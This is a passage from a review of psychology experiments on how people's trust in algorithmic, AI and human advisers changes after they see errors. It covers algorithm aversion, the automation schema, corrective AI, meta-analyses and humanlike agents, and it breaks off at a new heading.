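| Airlines, participant | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
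| Airlines, participant (larger repeat) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Admissions, another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model started higher in every study and fell further, which supports the version of the schema that predicts a steeper decline. The studies give much less support to the version in which trust in the machine ends up below trust in the human. After seeing the model, people in the larger airline study still had more confidence in it than in themselves, and in the admissions studies the two were about equal.

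The last row is the most relevant to a comparison of advisers because it is the only one in which the human was someone other than the participant. Confidence fell by 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the other person, and both drops were statistically significant. Seeing their own errors had no significant effect on participants' confidence in themselves. Part of the difference between model and human may therefore come from how people judge themselves compared with others. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against another person than against themselves, although Dietvorst and colleagues caution that this compares two separate experiments.

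### Whether the loss of confidence was a mistake

Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it, even though it was the better forecaster, but brought their estimates of its accuracy much closer to the truth. In the first admissions study, people who had seen no forecasts thought that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47 per cent of the time. People who had seen its forecasts put the figure at 28 per cent. Both estimates were too high, since the true figure was about 18 per cent, judging by the bonuses the model would have earned.

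People also overestimated their own accuracy. They put it at 37 per cent if they had seen no forecasts and 27 per cent if they had seen their own results, but the true figure was about 14. The estimate fell by 10 points for themselves and 18 for the model, so people revised their view of the model more. In the larger airline study, however, they revised both estimates by the same proportion. Before seeing any forecasts, people expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 16.7. After seeing how the relevant forecaster performed, they expected 15.2 and 8.4. Both estimates halved, as they would for a consistent reasoner who gave both forecasters' errors the same weight.

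People's bets are harder to defend than these beliefs. In every group that gave such estimates, people thought the model more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, including the groups that mostly bet against it. Among people in the larger airline study who thought the model more likely than themselves to predict perfectly, 63 per cent bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human. The harm from algorithm aversion in these studies therefore came less from false beliefs about the model than from reluctance to act on beliefs that were roughly right.

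One possible reason is that participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. These views fit the theory of stability attribution, but the evidence is only suggestive because the studies did not vary whether the model could learn.

The experiments also differed slightly from the paper's summary, which describes a loss of confidence after a human and an algorithm "make the same mistake". The human's mistakes were usually larger, and people saw a series of forecasts rather than a single error. No group saw the model forecast perfectly, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of an error from the effect of learning, over 10 or 15 trials, that the outcomes were hard to predict.

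### Repeats and contrary results

Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study, a repeat with 1,036 people, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. They found the effect again. Other researchers' results vary more, partly because they asked different questions.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They interpret the work by Dzindolet's and Dietvorst's groups as evidence about what happens after people see an algorithm err, which would make the findings compatible. In all four of Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, people had more confidence in the model than in the human, and only experience with the model changed this.

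Participants in the admissions studies also had to choose either the model or the human for all ten forecasts. They could not follow the model on most applicants and overrule it on one or two, so the choice was closer to being replaced by an aid than to being advised by one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts. They seem to have objected partly to giving up control.

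Experiments with two advisers at once do not show a general preference for the human either. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and a supposed human, and found high disuse of both. In *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016) asked 126 students to pick the safest route for a military convoy. A map implicitly favoured one route, and an intelligence officer on video recommended another. Slightly more students followed the officer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who saw the situation as riskier trusted the officer more, and those who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. Neither adviser visibly failed, so the experiment measured only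 initial preference.

Kox (2025) found no difference in how trustworthy people considered human and robotic partners after a failure. The study used a simulated military mission in which partners explained their failures afterwards, so it differs greatly from the forecasting studies. It resembles the pump experiments, in which trust fell quickly for both human and automated aids.

### The human was often a novice

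Nearly all of the early comparisons are hard to interpret because the human and machine aids differed in apparent expertise. In the terrain task, the human aid was a previous participant, a student with no more training than the person receiving the advice, while the machine was apparently built for the purpose. It is therefore unsurprising that students expected the machine to do better. They might have expected far fewer than 46 errors from the human aid if it had been an experienced army scout.

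The human forecasters in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were also novices. Most were online workers or people in their early twenties in a university laboratory, and they had never done the task before. But the experimenters described the admissions model as sophisticated, based on hundreds of past students and "put together by thoughtful analysts". The human forecasters and the model therefore differed in apparent expertise as well as in whether they were human.

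*The Turing Effect* (Lerch, Prietula and Kulik, 1997) compared trust in an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge, with trust in human advisers of different standing. People trusted the expert system more than a human novice, but not more than a human expert. Madhavan and Wiegmann's ratings before the luggage task followed the same pattern. In other studies that Dietvorst and colleagues cite, people preferred the human expert without first seeing the machine err. They gave more weight to an expert's forecast than to a statistical one, and when they imagined themselves as patients, they were more willing to follow a doctor than a computer.

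The objection therefore seriously weakens the schema's first claim, that people start out trusting machines more than other people. That may be true when the other person is a beginner, but it does not seem to be true when they are an expert.

The effect of expertise on the second claim, about the drop after an error, is less clear. Errors are more surprising from an expert, so expertise alone could explain a steeper fall for an expert-seeming machine than for a human beginner, and an expert human might suffer the same fall. But Madhavan and Wiegmann labeled both advisers as experts and still found a larger loss of reliance on the machine. This is a single result about reliance, not trust, and it appeared only with the less reliable advisers.

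In the forecasting studies, using a novice as the human alternative partly strengthens the evidence that people abandon a model after seeing it err. Many participants dropped a good model even though the novice was a poor alternative, and a human expert would presumably have drawn even more people away. But the novice comparison leaves it unclear why confidence fell further in the model than in the novice, since the model had been presented as the more skilled of the two.

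A fair comparison matches the expertise of the human and automated advisers and then lets both err. Later experiments do this, including those in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2024). *Who's the real expert here?* varied the expertise of both advisers in a convoy task and found that trust was biased towards the human.

### What the early designs cannot show about present AI

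These experiments are evidence of how people reacted to particular machines at a particular time. In 2002, students expected 14 errors from a contrast detector, a device with one narrow job. People today may expect more or less of a chatbot, and they may expect different things of the same system depending on whether it is adding up figures or giving medical advice. Researchers who use the starting level of trust to explain how far trust falls therefore have to measure that level again.

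The errors were also different. The admissions model's mistakes were matters of degree, with predictions off by about 23 percentiles on average for outcomes that nobody could have predicted well. A language model that cites a nonexistent court case makes a different kind of mistake, and the user may reasonably draw a different conclusion about the rest of its answer. Users also could not question the statistical model, whereas chatbot users can ask why it gave an answer or point out a mistake, and may get a correction, an apology, or a second error stated confidently.

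Exposure may also work differently. In the forecasting studies, people trusted the model less after seeing more of it. ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026) describes a Wharton study that found the opposite. People said at first that they would rather take ethical advice from a human, but they struggled to tell human and AI advice apart, and they trusted the AI's guidance more as they saw more of it. The difference may reflect the feedback people received rather than a greater willingness to forgive errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed the correct answer after every forecast, so participants could see the size of each miss. Ethical advice comes without a correct answer to check it against, so people who read more of it may never have seen the AI make what they would recognise as an error.

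## Experiments that match the expertise of human and AI advisers

Rieger and colleagues ran the X-ray experiment and two others online, with participants recruited between November 2020 and April 2021. In all three, the human adviser was an experienced colleague, so the machines were no longer compared with a beginner. The other two used the same design with different tasks. In one, participants decided how much to lend to fictional loan applicants after reading about their jobs, families, debts and securities. In the other, they worked for a simulated chemical plant and used the share of orange pixels in an image to judge how much of a container's contents was reactive.

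When the first experiment, on loans, contradicted the perfect automation schema, Rieger and colleagues used an X-ray task next, because earlier evidence for the schema came from visual detection tasks. The X-ray task still showed each patient's name, age, job and family status, which might have made human advice seem more fitting. The plant task removed these personal details but kept the same percentages in the images.

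The experimenters told every participant that their aid was more than 90 per cent reliable and that such aids were widely used. They described the AI as an innovative technology based on deep neural networks, the conventional decision support system as well established, and the colleague as someone who had handled many cases and knew which factors to focus on. Participants first studied three past cases, all decided correctly. As with the X-rays, half of the participants then received one obviously wrong recommendation. In the loan task, the aid recommended a full loan for someone with no job and heavy debts.

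### Trust in the expert, the AI and the conventional system

The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100, combining people who saw the error with people who did not.

| Task | Participants | Human expert | AI | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 281 | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-ray images | 268 | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical plant | 274 | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

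People trusted the human more than each machine in every task, and the differences were statistically significant. These averages include people who saw the error, so people could have trusted the machines more at first and lost that trust after the error. The partial repeat of the X-ray experiment, which used only error-free advice, makes this unlikely. People still trusted the human more than either machine, on both the single rating and the longer questionnaire. These results therefore contradict the perfect automation schema's first claim, that people start out trusting the machine more.

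The error lowered trust in the X-ray and plant tasks. In the loan task, average trust was 77.71 among people who saw the error and 81.48 among people who did not, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The effect of the error on trust did not depend significantly on who gave the advice in any of the three experiments.

Comparing the two machines also tests two opposing predictions. The perfect automation schema predicts that an error will reduce trust in the AI more than trust in the conventional system, while stability attribution predicts a smaller drop for the AI. Neither prediction held, as people trusted the two machines about equally and the error did not change that. Rieger and colleagues suggest that most people may see both as the same kind of black box, in which case describing one as "AI" was too weak a manipulation to test either theory.

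In the loan task, participants trusted the human more than the machines, even though they did not rate the human as more reliable or stay closer to the human's recommendations. Expected accuracy therefore does not fully explain the difference in trust. One possible reason is responsibility. A bank clerk may trust a colleague partly because the colleague will have to answer for a bad loan. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the adviser took responsibility for its actions, participants gave the human 5.08, the AI 3.66 and the conventional system 3.40. The gap was wider in the X-ray task, where the human scored 5.07 and the AI 2.68. But the experiments only measured responsibility and trust, so they cannot show that one led to the other.

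People's preferences reversed when Rieger and colleagues asked whether they would want a human, an AI or a conventional system to be the only judge of their own case. For loans, willingness averaged 2.79 out of 7 for the human, 3.68 for the AI and 3.93 for the conventional system. Only the conventional system was clearly preferred to the human in the X-ray task, and only the AI was in the plant task. All of these averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so people were generally reluctant to accept any sole judge, though less reluctant with some machines. Rieger and colleagues think that people value a colleague's broad knowledge when they work together, but value consistency and freedom from bias when someone is assessing them. If so, the greater trust in human experts applies to people taking advice and may not extend to patients or loan applicants.

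### How much the equal forgiveness proves

"Forgiveness did not differ" means that Rieger and colleagues found no significant interaction, so they did not detect that the error's effect on trust depended on the adviser. Because each person gave only one trust rating, they had to take the difference between people who had and had not seen the error, and then compare these differences across advisers, which is hard to do precisely.

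The published statistics allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. In the X-ray experiment, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 20 points, and the adviser's error lowered trust by about 6 points on average. With 40 to 50 people in each group, the difference between the drop for the human and the drop for the AI has a margin of error of about ±12 points. If trust had really dropped by 1 point for the human and 11 for the AI, the experiment would probably have missed the difference. Pooling all three experiments would reduce the margin to about ±6 points, still as large as the average drop in the X-ray task.

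Rieger and colleagues planned for 300 people per experiment, to have a nearly 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect they describe as small to medium. For the interaction, however, an effect of that size would mean that trust dropped about 17 points more for both machines than for the human. The experiments were well equipped to find differences in the level of trust, but much less so for differences in forgiveness.

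They still count against the stronger versions of the schema. Suppose that users initially expect 90 per cent reliability, again give this belief the weight of 20 past recommendations, and count one error by a machine as six. After ten recommendations, the error would have lowered the machine's expected reliability by about 16 points and the human's by 3. If trust moves roughly in step with expected reliability, this 13-point gap would very probably have appeared in at least one of the three experiments. Ordinary belief updating produces a gap of a point or less, which would not have appeared in any of them.

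Rieger and colleagues also excluded 77 people, about one in six of those who received the bad advice, for following the wrong recommendation exactly. They could not tell whether these people had stopped paying attention or trusted the aid too much. Some were presumably among the most trusting participants, so excluding them may exaggerate the drop. Uneven exclusions would also distort the comparison between advisers. For example, people who trust a human expert more might also be more likely to follow that expert's advice when it is obviously wrong. Excluding them would make the drop for the human expert look too large and could hide leniency towards the human.

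The descriptions did not match the advisers perfectly either. The experimenters described only the colleague as knowing which factors to attend to, and only the AI as innovative. Novelty probably doesn't explain the AI's lower score, since the well-established conventional system did about as badly. A harder problem is that nobody knows how many participants believed the colleague existed. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier studies share the problem. Disbelief would tend to make participants react more similarly to the advisers. The human's lead in trust is therefore more secure than the finding on forgiveness, which disbelief could have helped produce.

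### Following the same people through a run of errors

Rieger and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses in a 2024 experiment that returned to the simulated X-ray task. They described the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice, and each participant worked with only one. The advice was perfect in the first phase, contained errors in the second and was perfect again in the third. The researchers measured trust, reliance and perceived reliability in each phase, so they could follow any fall and recovery in the same people.

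Comparing each person's ratings before and after an error removes much of the noise, because someone who gives high ratings in general does so both times. Suppose ratings again have a standard deviation of 20 points, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure). Following 50 people through an error would then measure the average drop almost twice as precisely as comparing 50 people who saw an error with 50 who did not.

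Trust, reliance and perceived reliability all rose, fell and recovered as the advice changed. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice, and perceived reliability followed the same order. This supports the objection that machines did better in the early experiments because the human adviser was a novice. Forgiveness after the errors did not differ among the three advisers.

If people lose trust because an error violates their expectations, trust in the expert should have fallen more than trust in the novice, whatever happened to trust in the AI. Rieger and colleagues found no sign of this. Their result raises doubts about both the surprise mechanism and the claim that people react to machines in a special way. It does not explain why Madhavan and Wiegmann's participants reduced their reliance on expert machines faster than on expert humans. The less accurate advisers in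 Madhavan and Wiegmann's study were wrong three times in ten from the start, whereas every adviser in Rieger and colleagues' 2024 experiment first built up a perfect record.

That order may matter a lot, because people with a mild all-or-none belief react much like everyone else once they have seen the machine work well. Repeated measurement makes a real difference easier to detect, but failing to find one is still weaker evidence than showing that any difference must be small.

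The term "imperfect automation schema" dates from the 2022 experiments, where it covered both conventional systems and AI. Rieger and colleagues later applied it to AI and specified that trust in AI stays below trust in human experts. The definition needs the word "experts" because the AI ranked above the human novice in 2024.

### When an AI catches the expert's mistake

The human and AI advisers in these experiments worked separately, but in many workplaces an AI checks a human expert's work, so one error can affect trust in both. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. Their 157 participants acted as students planning their courses with a human academic adviser.

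In half of the conditions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser at first failed to notice. The adviser then either found the problem alone by checking a rule book, asked an AI to verify the choice, or received an alert from an AI that monitored the session automatically. The other conditions had no invalid course. Every session ended with a correct schedule, and participants could not check the advice themselves.

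The adviser's lapse did no lasting harm, but people who saw it found the adviser less trustworthy. When no AI was involved, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 63.92 out of 100, compared with 84.55 among people who saw no lapse. When the adviser consulted an AI, the ratings were 67.25 and 83.31. People who saw the lapse were also less willing to use the adviser again. On most measures, the lapse had the largest effect without an AI and the smallest with automatic monitoring, but these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the AI may have reduced the effect slightly.

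People did not trust an AI that had caught the adviser's mistake more than one that had found nothing to correct. They may have learned little about the AI, since it gave no reasons and did not say how confident it was. Finding a course that breaks the rules is also roughly what people would expect such a program to do.

This evidence covers trust only after a human's error. The AI was always right, so Kim and colleagues cannot say whether people would have forgiven it as readily as the human adviser. As in the 2022 experiments, each participant gave ratings only once, so the drop is again a difference between groups. Kim and colleagues tested their null results more thoroughly than Rieger's group did. They calculated Bayes factors, which express how strongly the data favour leaving an effect out of the statistical model. The Bayes factors for leaving out any difference between the two ways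 of using the AI ranged from 3.7 to 6.7, which is modest support for "no difference". A non-significant test alone would not have provided such support. A similar analysis of forgiveness towards human and AI advisers would be very useful.

The adviser lost about 21 points in the condition without an AI, several times the average drop in the X-ray experiment. This may be because people judge an error against the rest of an adviser's record. Kim's participants met the adviser only once, so the lapse was a large part of what they knew, whereas the mistake in the X-ray task came among nine correct recommendations. The larger drop is therefore not evidence that people are harder on academic advisers than on radiologists.

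Participants also disagreed more about the expertise of an adviser who had erred. On a seven-point scale, the standard deviation of their ratings was 0.86 without an error and 1.30 with one. Some people seem to have given the error little weight while others took it seriously. Averages don't show this disagreement, so two advisers could lose the same amount of trust on average even if quite different people forgave each of them.

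### Other reactions to the same mistake

At least one newer comparison, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, does find that people forgive AI less, though only in their behaviour. People estimated weights and judged attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert, who gave accurate estimates and then made a large error. When the adviser also apologised, reliance, measured by how far people moved towards the advice, fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. People's confidence in the advice did not show this difference.

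OwnYourAI sells AI services, and its summary is a weaker source than the study itself would be. The apology also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because people may have found an apology from a program less convincing. Still, one would expect a split between reliance and confidence if trust affects reliance more strongly for machines, as it did in the pump experiments. The findings by Rieger's group on trust and this finding on reliance could then both be right.

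People can punish or forgive an error only if they recognize it as one. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and attributed the score to either a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed it came from an AI.

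Goulas and colleagues measured how well experts correct an error, not their trust after an error or their general preference. Their result still points to a gap in the other experiments, because a teacher who lets the AI's score stand may think it was right and so have no reason to trust the AI less. Rieger and colleagues made their errors obvious and excluded people who followed them, so they studied forgiveness only among those who had recognised the mistake. If people recognise fewer of an AI's mistakes than a human's, an AI could keep more trust in daily use than a human with the same error rate, even if people are equally forgiving of the mistakes they do notice.

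An error can also make people angry or disappointed without changing how much they trust the adviser. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (2025) compared emotional responses to human and AI errors. Its results suggest that the response depended on whether a human or an AI had erred and on how much experience people attributed to it. Perceived agency had no significant effect, which fits somewhat poorly with the betrayal theory that errors hurt more when they come from something that seems able to think and act for itself. But the study measured emotions, so it doesn't directly show how much an error reduces trust.

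### Preferences without an error

Many recent studies test only whether people prefer human or AI advice, and some contradict the claim that people initially trust AI less than a human expert. In the first of their two experiments, Han and Ko showed the same investment recommendation to 189 South Korean adults who had invested in funds. They attributed it either to certified financial experts with more than ten years' experience or to an AI system. Trust averaged 4.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts, and people were also more willing to rely on the AI (4.63 against 4.12). Whether the product was risky or safe made no significant difference.

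Neither adviser had made a mistake yet, so this comparison measures only initial trust, and it is a clear exception to the imperfect automation schema. The AI led by about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly less than the human expert's lead of about 0.5 over the AI in Rieger's loan task. Both tasks involve money and both human advisers were experts, so neither the subject nor the expertise explains the reversal.

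Han and Ko attribute this to the quantitative task, the clients' lack of skill in judging the advice, and the delay before results arrive. The quantitative task cannot be the whole explanation, because estimating the bright share of an X-ray image is also quantitative. Another possible reason is that an investment adviser may have interests of their own. In the experimental market described earlier, fear of betrayal put investors off the human expert. A colleague who helps assess loan applications gives less cause for suspicion.

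Two other recent studies also measure preference without a staged error. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a partly machine-written news article a human had written. The students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students when the machine-written parts came from GPT-2, an early language model. They also relied more on linguistic experts than on other students. Both findings fit the 2024 X-ray experiment, in which the novice came last. In an experiment with 1,502 US adults, described in PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, participants again favored the human professional.

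Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, can show how typical such findings are. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight aversion to AI, averaging 0.21 standard deviations. They think this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who had to decide whether to follow advice preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. The preference was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Users of an aid must decide whether to follow its advice, so studies that only ask people to rate advice may understate users' preference for human advice.

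Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people favour AI if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the advice to be personal. Otherwise they favour humans. Coders rated tasks on both dimensions, and Qin and colleagues then compared 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 elsewhere. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task where people prefer AI, and diagnosing skin cancer as one where they prefer humans.

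The rule describes averages, and individual studies vary widely around them. In one version of their analysis, Qin and colleagues divided the tasks at the median ratings and estimated that 80 per cent of new results for the tasks most favourable to AI would fall between a preference for humans of 0.26 and a preference for AI of 0.66. A single experiment that finds a preference for humans in such a task is therefore not very surprising.

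Rieger's three tasks fit the rule only loosely. If the need for personal treatment were decisive, the human's lead over the AI should have been smallest in the chemical plant, where there was no person to consider. The lead was 12 points there, 17 for the X-rays and only 8 for the loans, which were as personal as the X-rays. Perceived capability might explain the rest, but the meta-analysis compares AI with humans in general. People may well think an AI is better than most humans at estimating the share of orange pixels, but not better than an experienced colleague who does this for a living.

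None of the three meta-analyses isolates trust after an error. Qin and colleagues tested whether the preference depended on factors such as the study design, the country's unemployment rate and whether the AI was a robot, but they did not test whether it depended on participants having seen the adviser fail. They included the terrain experiments by Dzindolet's group and the forecasting studies by Dietvorst's, in which many people had seen errors, along with studies that only asked people whose advice they would prefer. An average across both kinds of study cannot show whether people favoured the human from the start or turned to the human after the machine had failed.

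## Experiments that give machines human features

Rieger and colleagues found that people forgave an AI about as readily as a human expert. This is a problem for the theory of trust resilience, because if people aren't especially lenient with other people, a program can't gain that leniency by having a face. But the AI in those experiments was only described on a screen, and a face or a voice might affect people in ways that a description does not. To test this, researchers have to give machines human features and then make the machines fail.

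### A computer, an avatar and a human

De Visser and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, varying how the agents looked and behaved. Participants searched for patterns with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. De Visser's earlier conference paper, *The World is not Enough* (2012), was also about trust in such "cognitive agents".

People's trust declined less when the agent was more humanlike. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, summarise the same work and add that people initially trusted the more humanlike agents less. This fits the perfect automation schema but goes against the idea that human features make a good first impression.

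The lower starting point also makes the smaller loss of trust harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people initially trust the computer at 90 out of 100 and the human at 75, but trust both at 20 by the end, when the advice is nearly always wrong. Trust in the computer has dropped by 70 points and trust in the human by 55. Trust in the human looks more resilient only because it started lower. Trust in the humanlike agent would be resilient in a stronger sense only if it overtook trust in the computer as the advice got worse.

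The differences between agents were larger when uncertainty was greater. This may be because people who can't check advice have to rely on their impression of the adviser. A screener who sees a biopsy result after every scan can count the program's errors, so its face should affect their trust less than it affects the trust of a screener who seldom learns the outcome. If this explanation is right, human features affect trust most where users are least able to notice that the advice has got worse.

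Humanlike trust repair largely removed the differences in trust between the agents. This may be because an apology is itself a human feature, so adding one to a plain computer changes the computer more than it would change a human. If so, a few well-chosen words can substitute for a humanlike face. Alternatively, the repair may have restored so much trust in every agent that little difference remained.

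### When lasting trust is a mistake

Making an aid's advice steadily worse is a good way to lower trust, but it is a poor test of whether resilient trust is useful. If accuracy falls towards zero, the users whose trust lasts longest are misusing the aid, because they still follow it when they should have abandoned it.

If an aid's accuracy falls in four equally long stages, from 100 per cent to 67.5, 50 and finally 0, a user who would be right 40 per cent of the time alone does best to follow it for the first three stages and then work alone. This makes them right 64 per cent of the time overall, compared with 54 per cent if they follow the aid throughout and 55 per cent if they abandon it after the first stage.

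Resilient trust therefore helps this user in the two middle stages and harms them in the last. A single measure of how slowly trust declined combines the benefit and the harm, so it cannot show whether a humanlike agent led people to better or worse decisions. When a user should stop following the aid also depends on their own skill. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time alone should stop after the first stage, and trusting the aid for longer gives them fewer correct answers.

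De Visser has since said, in George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, that teams of people and robots need calibrated trust, not the most trust possible. A test of whether human features help would need an aid that makes occasional mistakes but still performs better than its user. Resilient trust would then be an advantage, and a sharp loss of trust would be disuse.

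### Four tutors with worsening advice

The four accuracy levels in that example come from *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), the vocabulary experiment that repeated the 2016 design. For each foreign word, participants first guessed its meaning alone, then saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. Some of the 60 participants had watched a video introducing the four agents.

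Trust fell as the advice got worse, and it fell differently for different agents. But Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that any agent's human features protected it from this loss of trust. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a difference between the agents, but the difference did not take the form that the theory predicts.

Sixty people were probably enough to reveal a large effect. Because everyone worked with all four agents, a comparison of two agents would, by a standard calculation, have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations in how far trust declined. That is about 9 points on a 100-point scale if the difference between one person's two declines has a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). Trust might well fall by 50 points when an agent goes from always right to always wrong. The experiment would probably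 have detected the effect if human features reduced that fall by 10 points, but it could easily have missed a reduction of 2.5 points.

Having each participant work with all four agents has drawbacks, however. If the researchers divided the 96 words evenly, each participant saw only six words per agent at each level of accuracy, which leaves little time to notice that the advice has got worse. Trust may also carry over from one agent to the next. In *Generalisation of Anthropomorphic Stereotype*, people were more likely to trust a less humanlike robot if they had first met a humanlike one, and they trusted the humanlike robot less if they had met the less humanlike one first. Such carry-over would make the four tutors seem more alike than if a separate group of people had used each one.

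The experiments also used different agents, with a robot and a smart speaker in place of the avatar. Many people already have an opinion of smart speakers from using them at home. A smart speaker also has a human voice but no face, so it is debatable where it belongs on a single scale of humanness. The 2016 effect could depend on the task or on particular agents. It could also be smaller than it first appeared, since effects in psychology often shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment.

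### A robot between an AI and a person

Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, made their agents fail more abruptly. Participants solved 36 problems, either doing mental arithmetic or naming the emotion in a photograph of a face. A picture on the screen showed their partner, which was an AI agent, a person or a social robot with a humanlike body. The partner's first twelve answers were correct, the next twelve were wrong and the last twelve were correct. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the task and after every four problems, so the researchers could separate initial trust from the drop after the errors.

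Before starting the arithmetic task, people trusted the AI more than the person. During the first twelve problems, they trusted the AI more across the two tasks. After four wrong answers, trust in the AI had dropped further than trust in the person. The perfect automation schema predicts this steeper decline, but it conflicts with the finding by Rieger's group that people forgave human and machine aids equally.

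The human partner's expertise may explain the conflict. Maehigashi and colleagues described the person as a collaborator who had answered the same problems earlier, so the AI was again compared with a human who had no apparent special skill. Once the errors had begun, trust in the three partners no longer differed significantly. The AI had lost its lead but had not fallen clearly behind, much like the algorithm in the study of investment advice. The difference between the drops in trust only just reached statistical significance, in an analysis of 156 of the 258 people recruited.

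Trust in the robot was between trust in the AI and trust in the person, but did not differ significantly from either. This pattern is consistent with a humanlike body giving some protection against lost trust, but the robot may have been no better protected than the AI. Participants also saw only a picture of the robot, which is a weak substitute for meeting one.

Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that human features might reduce overtrust before an error and undertrust after it. If so, a humanlike machine's errors would disappoint people less because they expected less of it from the start, rather than because of social leniency. The lower initial trust in de Visser's more humanlike agents fits this explanation. However, a designer could get the same benefit by telling users how often the machine is wrong.

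### Ratings and choices

Human features can change how much people say they trust an aid without changing how they use it. In *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), people worked towards a shared goal with a computer, a virtual character or a human agent, making a series of decisions that depended on each other. Participants reported more trust in the more humanlike agents, but whether they adopted an agent's advice depended only on how good the advice was.

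Human features increased trust as measured by ratings but had no effect on choices, so the conclusion depends on the measure. If choices are the better measure, the features did little harm or good, because participants followed good advice and rejected bad advice with or without them. The result also fits the finding that human features matter more under uncertainty, since participants who can tell good advice from bad have less need to rely on those features.

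An experiment with a medical app found nearly the reverse. Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, asked 45 students and 45 people aged 64 to 83 to imagine that they had diabetes and answer 30 questions about managing it. A third worked alone. The others had advice from a smartphone app, which showed a picture of either gears or a smiling doctor. The app was right on 20 of the 30 questions and made its first mistake on the eighth. The doctor's picture raised trust mainly among the younger adults, but it affected how much both age groups depended on the app.

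A picture of a doctor suggests medical training as well as humanity, and gears suggest neither, so the comparison mixes humanlikeness with expertise. The early experiments that compared a purpose-built machine with an untrained student had the same weakness, but there expertise favoured the machine. The difference between younger and older adults is also uncertain, because only about 15 people in each age group used each version. Pak and colleagues think such pictures could help where people underuse a reasonably reliable aid, but the pictures could also encourage people to rely too much on an app that is wrong one time in three.

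*The mind in the machine* criticises experiments of this type because they change a machine's appearance without measuring whether people then see it as more humanlike. If people don't see it that way, a null result is not evidence about the effect of anthropomorphism. If trust does rise, it may be because the picture is friendlier or more attractive.

Gall and Stanton checked whether people saw their humanlike AI teammate as more human than their machinelike one. Their 31 participants played a simple air traffic control game, guiding aircraft past enemy fire in 40-second rounds while the teammate recommended routes. In half of the rounds, the teammate had a man's face, wore a shirt marked "AI" and spoke a short greeting. In the others, it had a machinelike picture and was silent. On a seven-point scale of human likeness, participants rated the humanlike teammate 4.76 and the machinelike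 one 2.03.

All the teammates made errors at the same rate, with 10 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives. Participants accepted only about a fifth of the 8,195 recommendations in the analysis, and they accepted more from the humanlike teammates. For the statistical model's baseline conditions, the published coefficients imply that people accepted about 31 per cent of recommendations from a humanlike teammate and 23 per cent from a machinelike one.

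This advantage depended on the circumstances. Gall and Stanton also varied the teammates' military rank, from one to three stars, and whether the aircraft carried passengers or supplies. When it carried supplies, the combined coefficients show no advantage for a one-star humanlike teammate, and people were more likely to accept advice from a two-star machinelike teammate than from a two-star humanlike one. The analysis treats thousands of decisions as independent although only 31 people made them, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. Gall and Stanton also describe an earlier experiment with the same game, in which human features had no significant effect on trust.

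The diabetes experiment and the air traffic game both show how much people rely on an imperfect aid over a whole session. Neither measured trust just before and just after an error, so if people relied more on a humanlike aid, it could be because they kept more trust in it after mistakes or because they followed it more readily throughout.

### Blame for a shared failure

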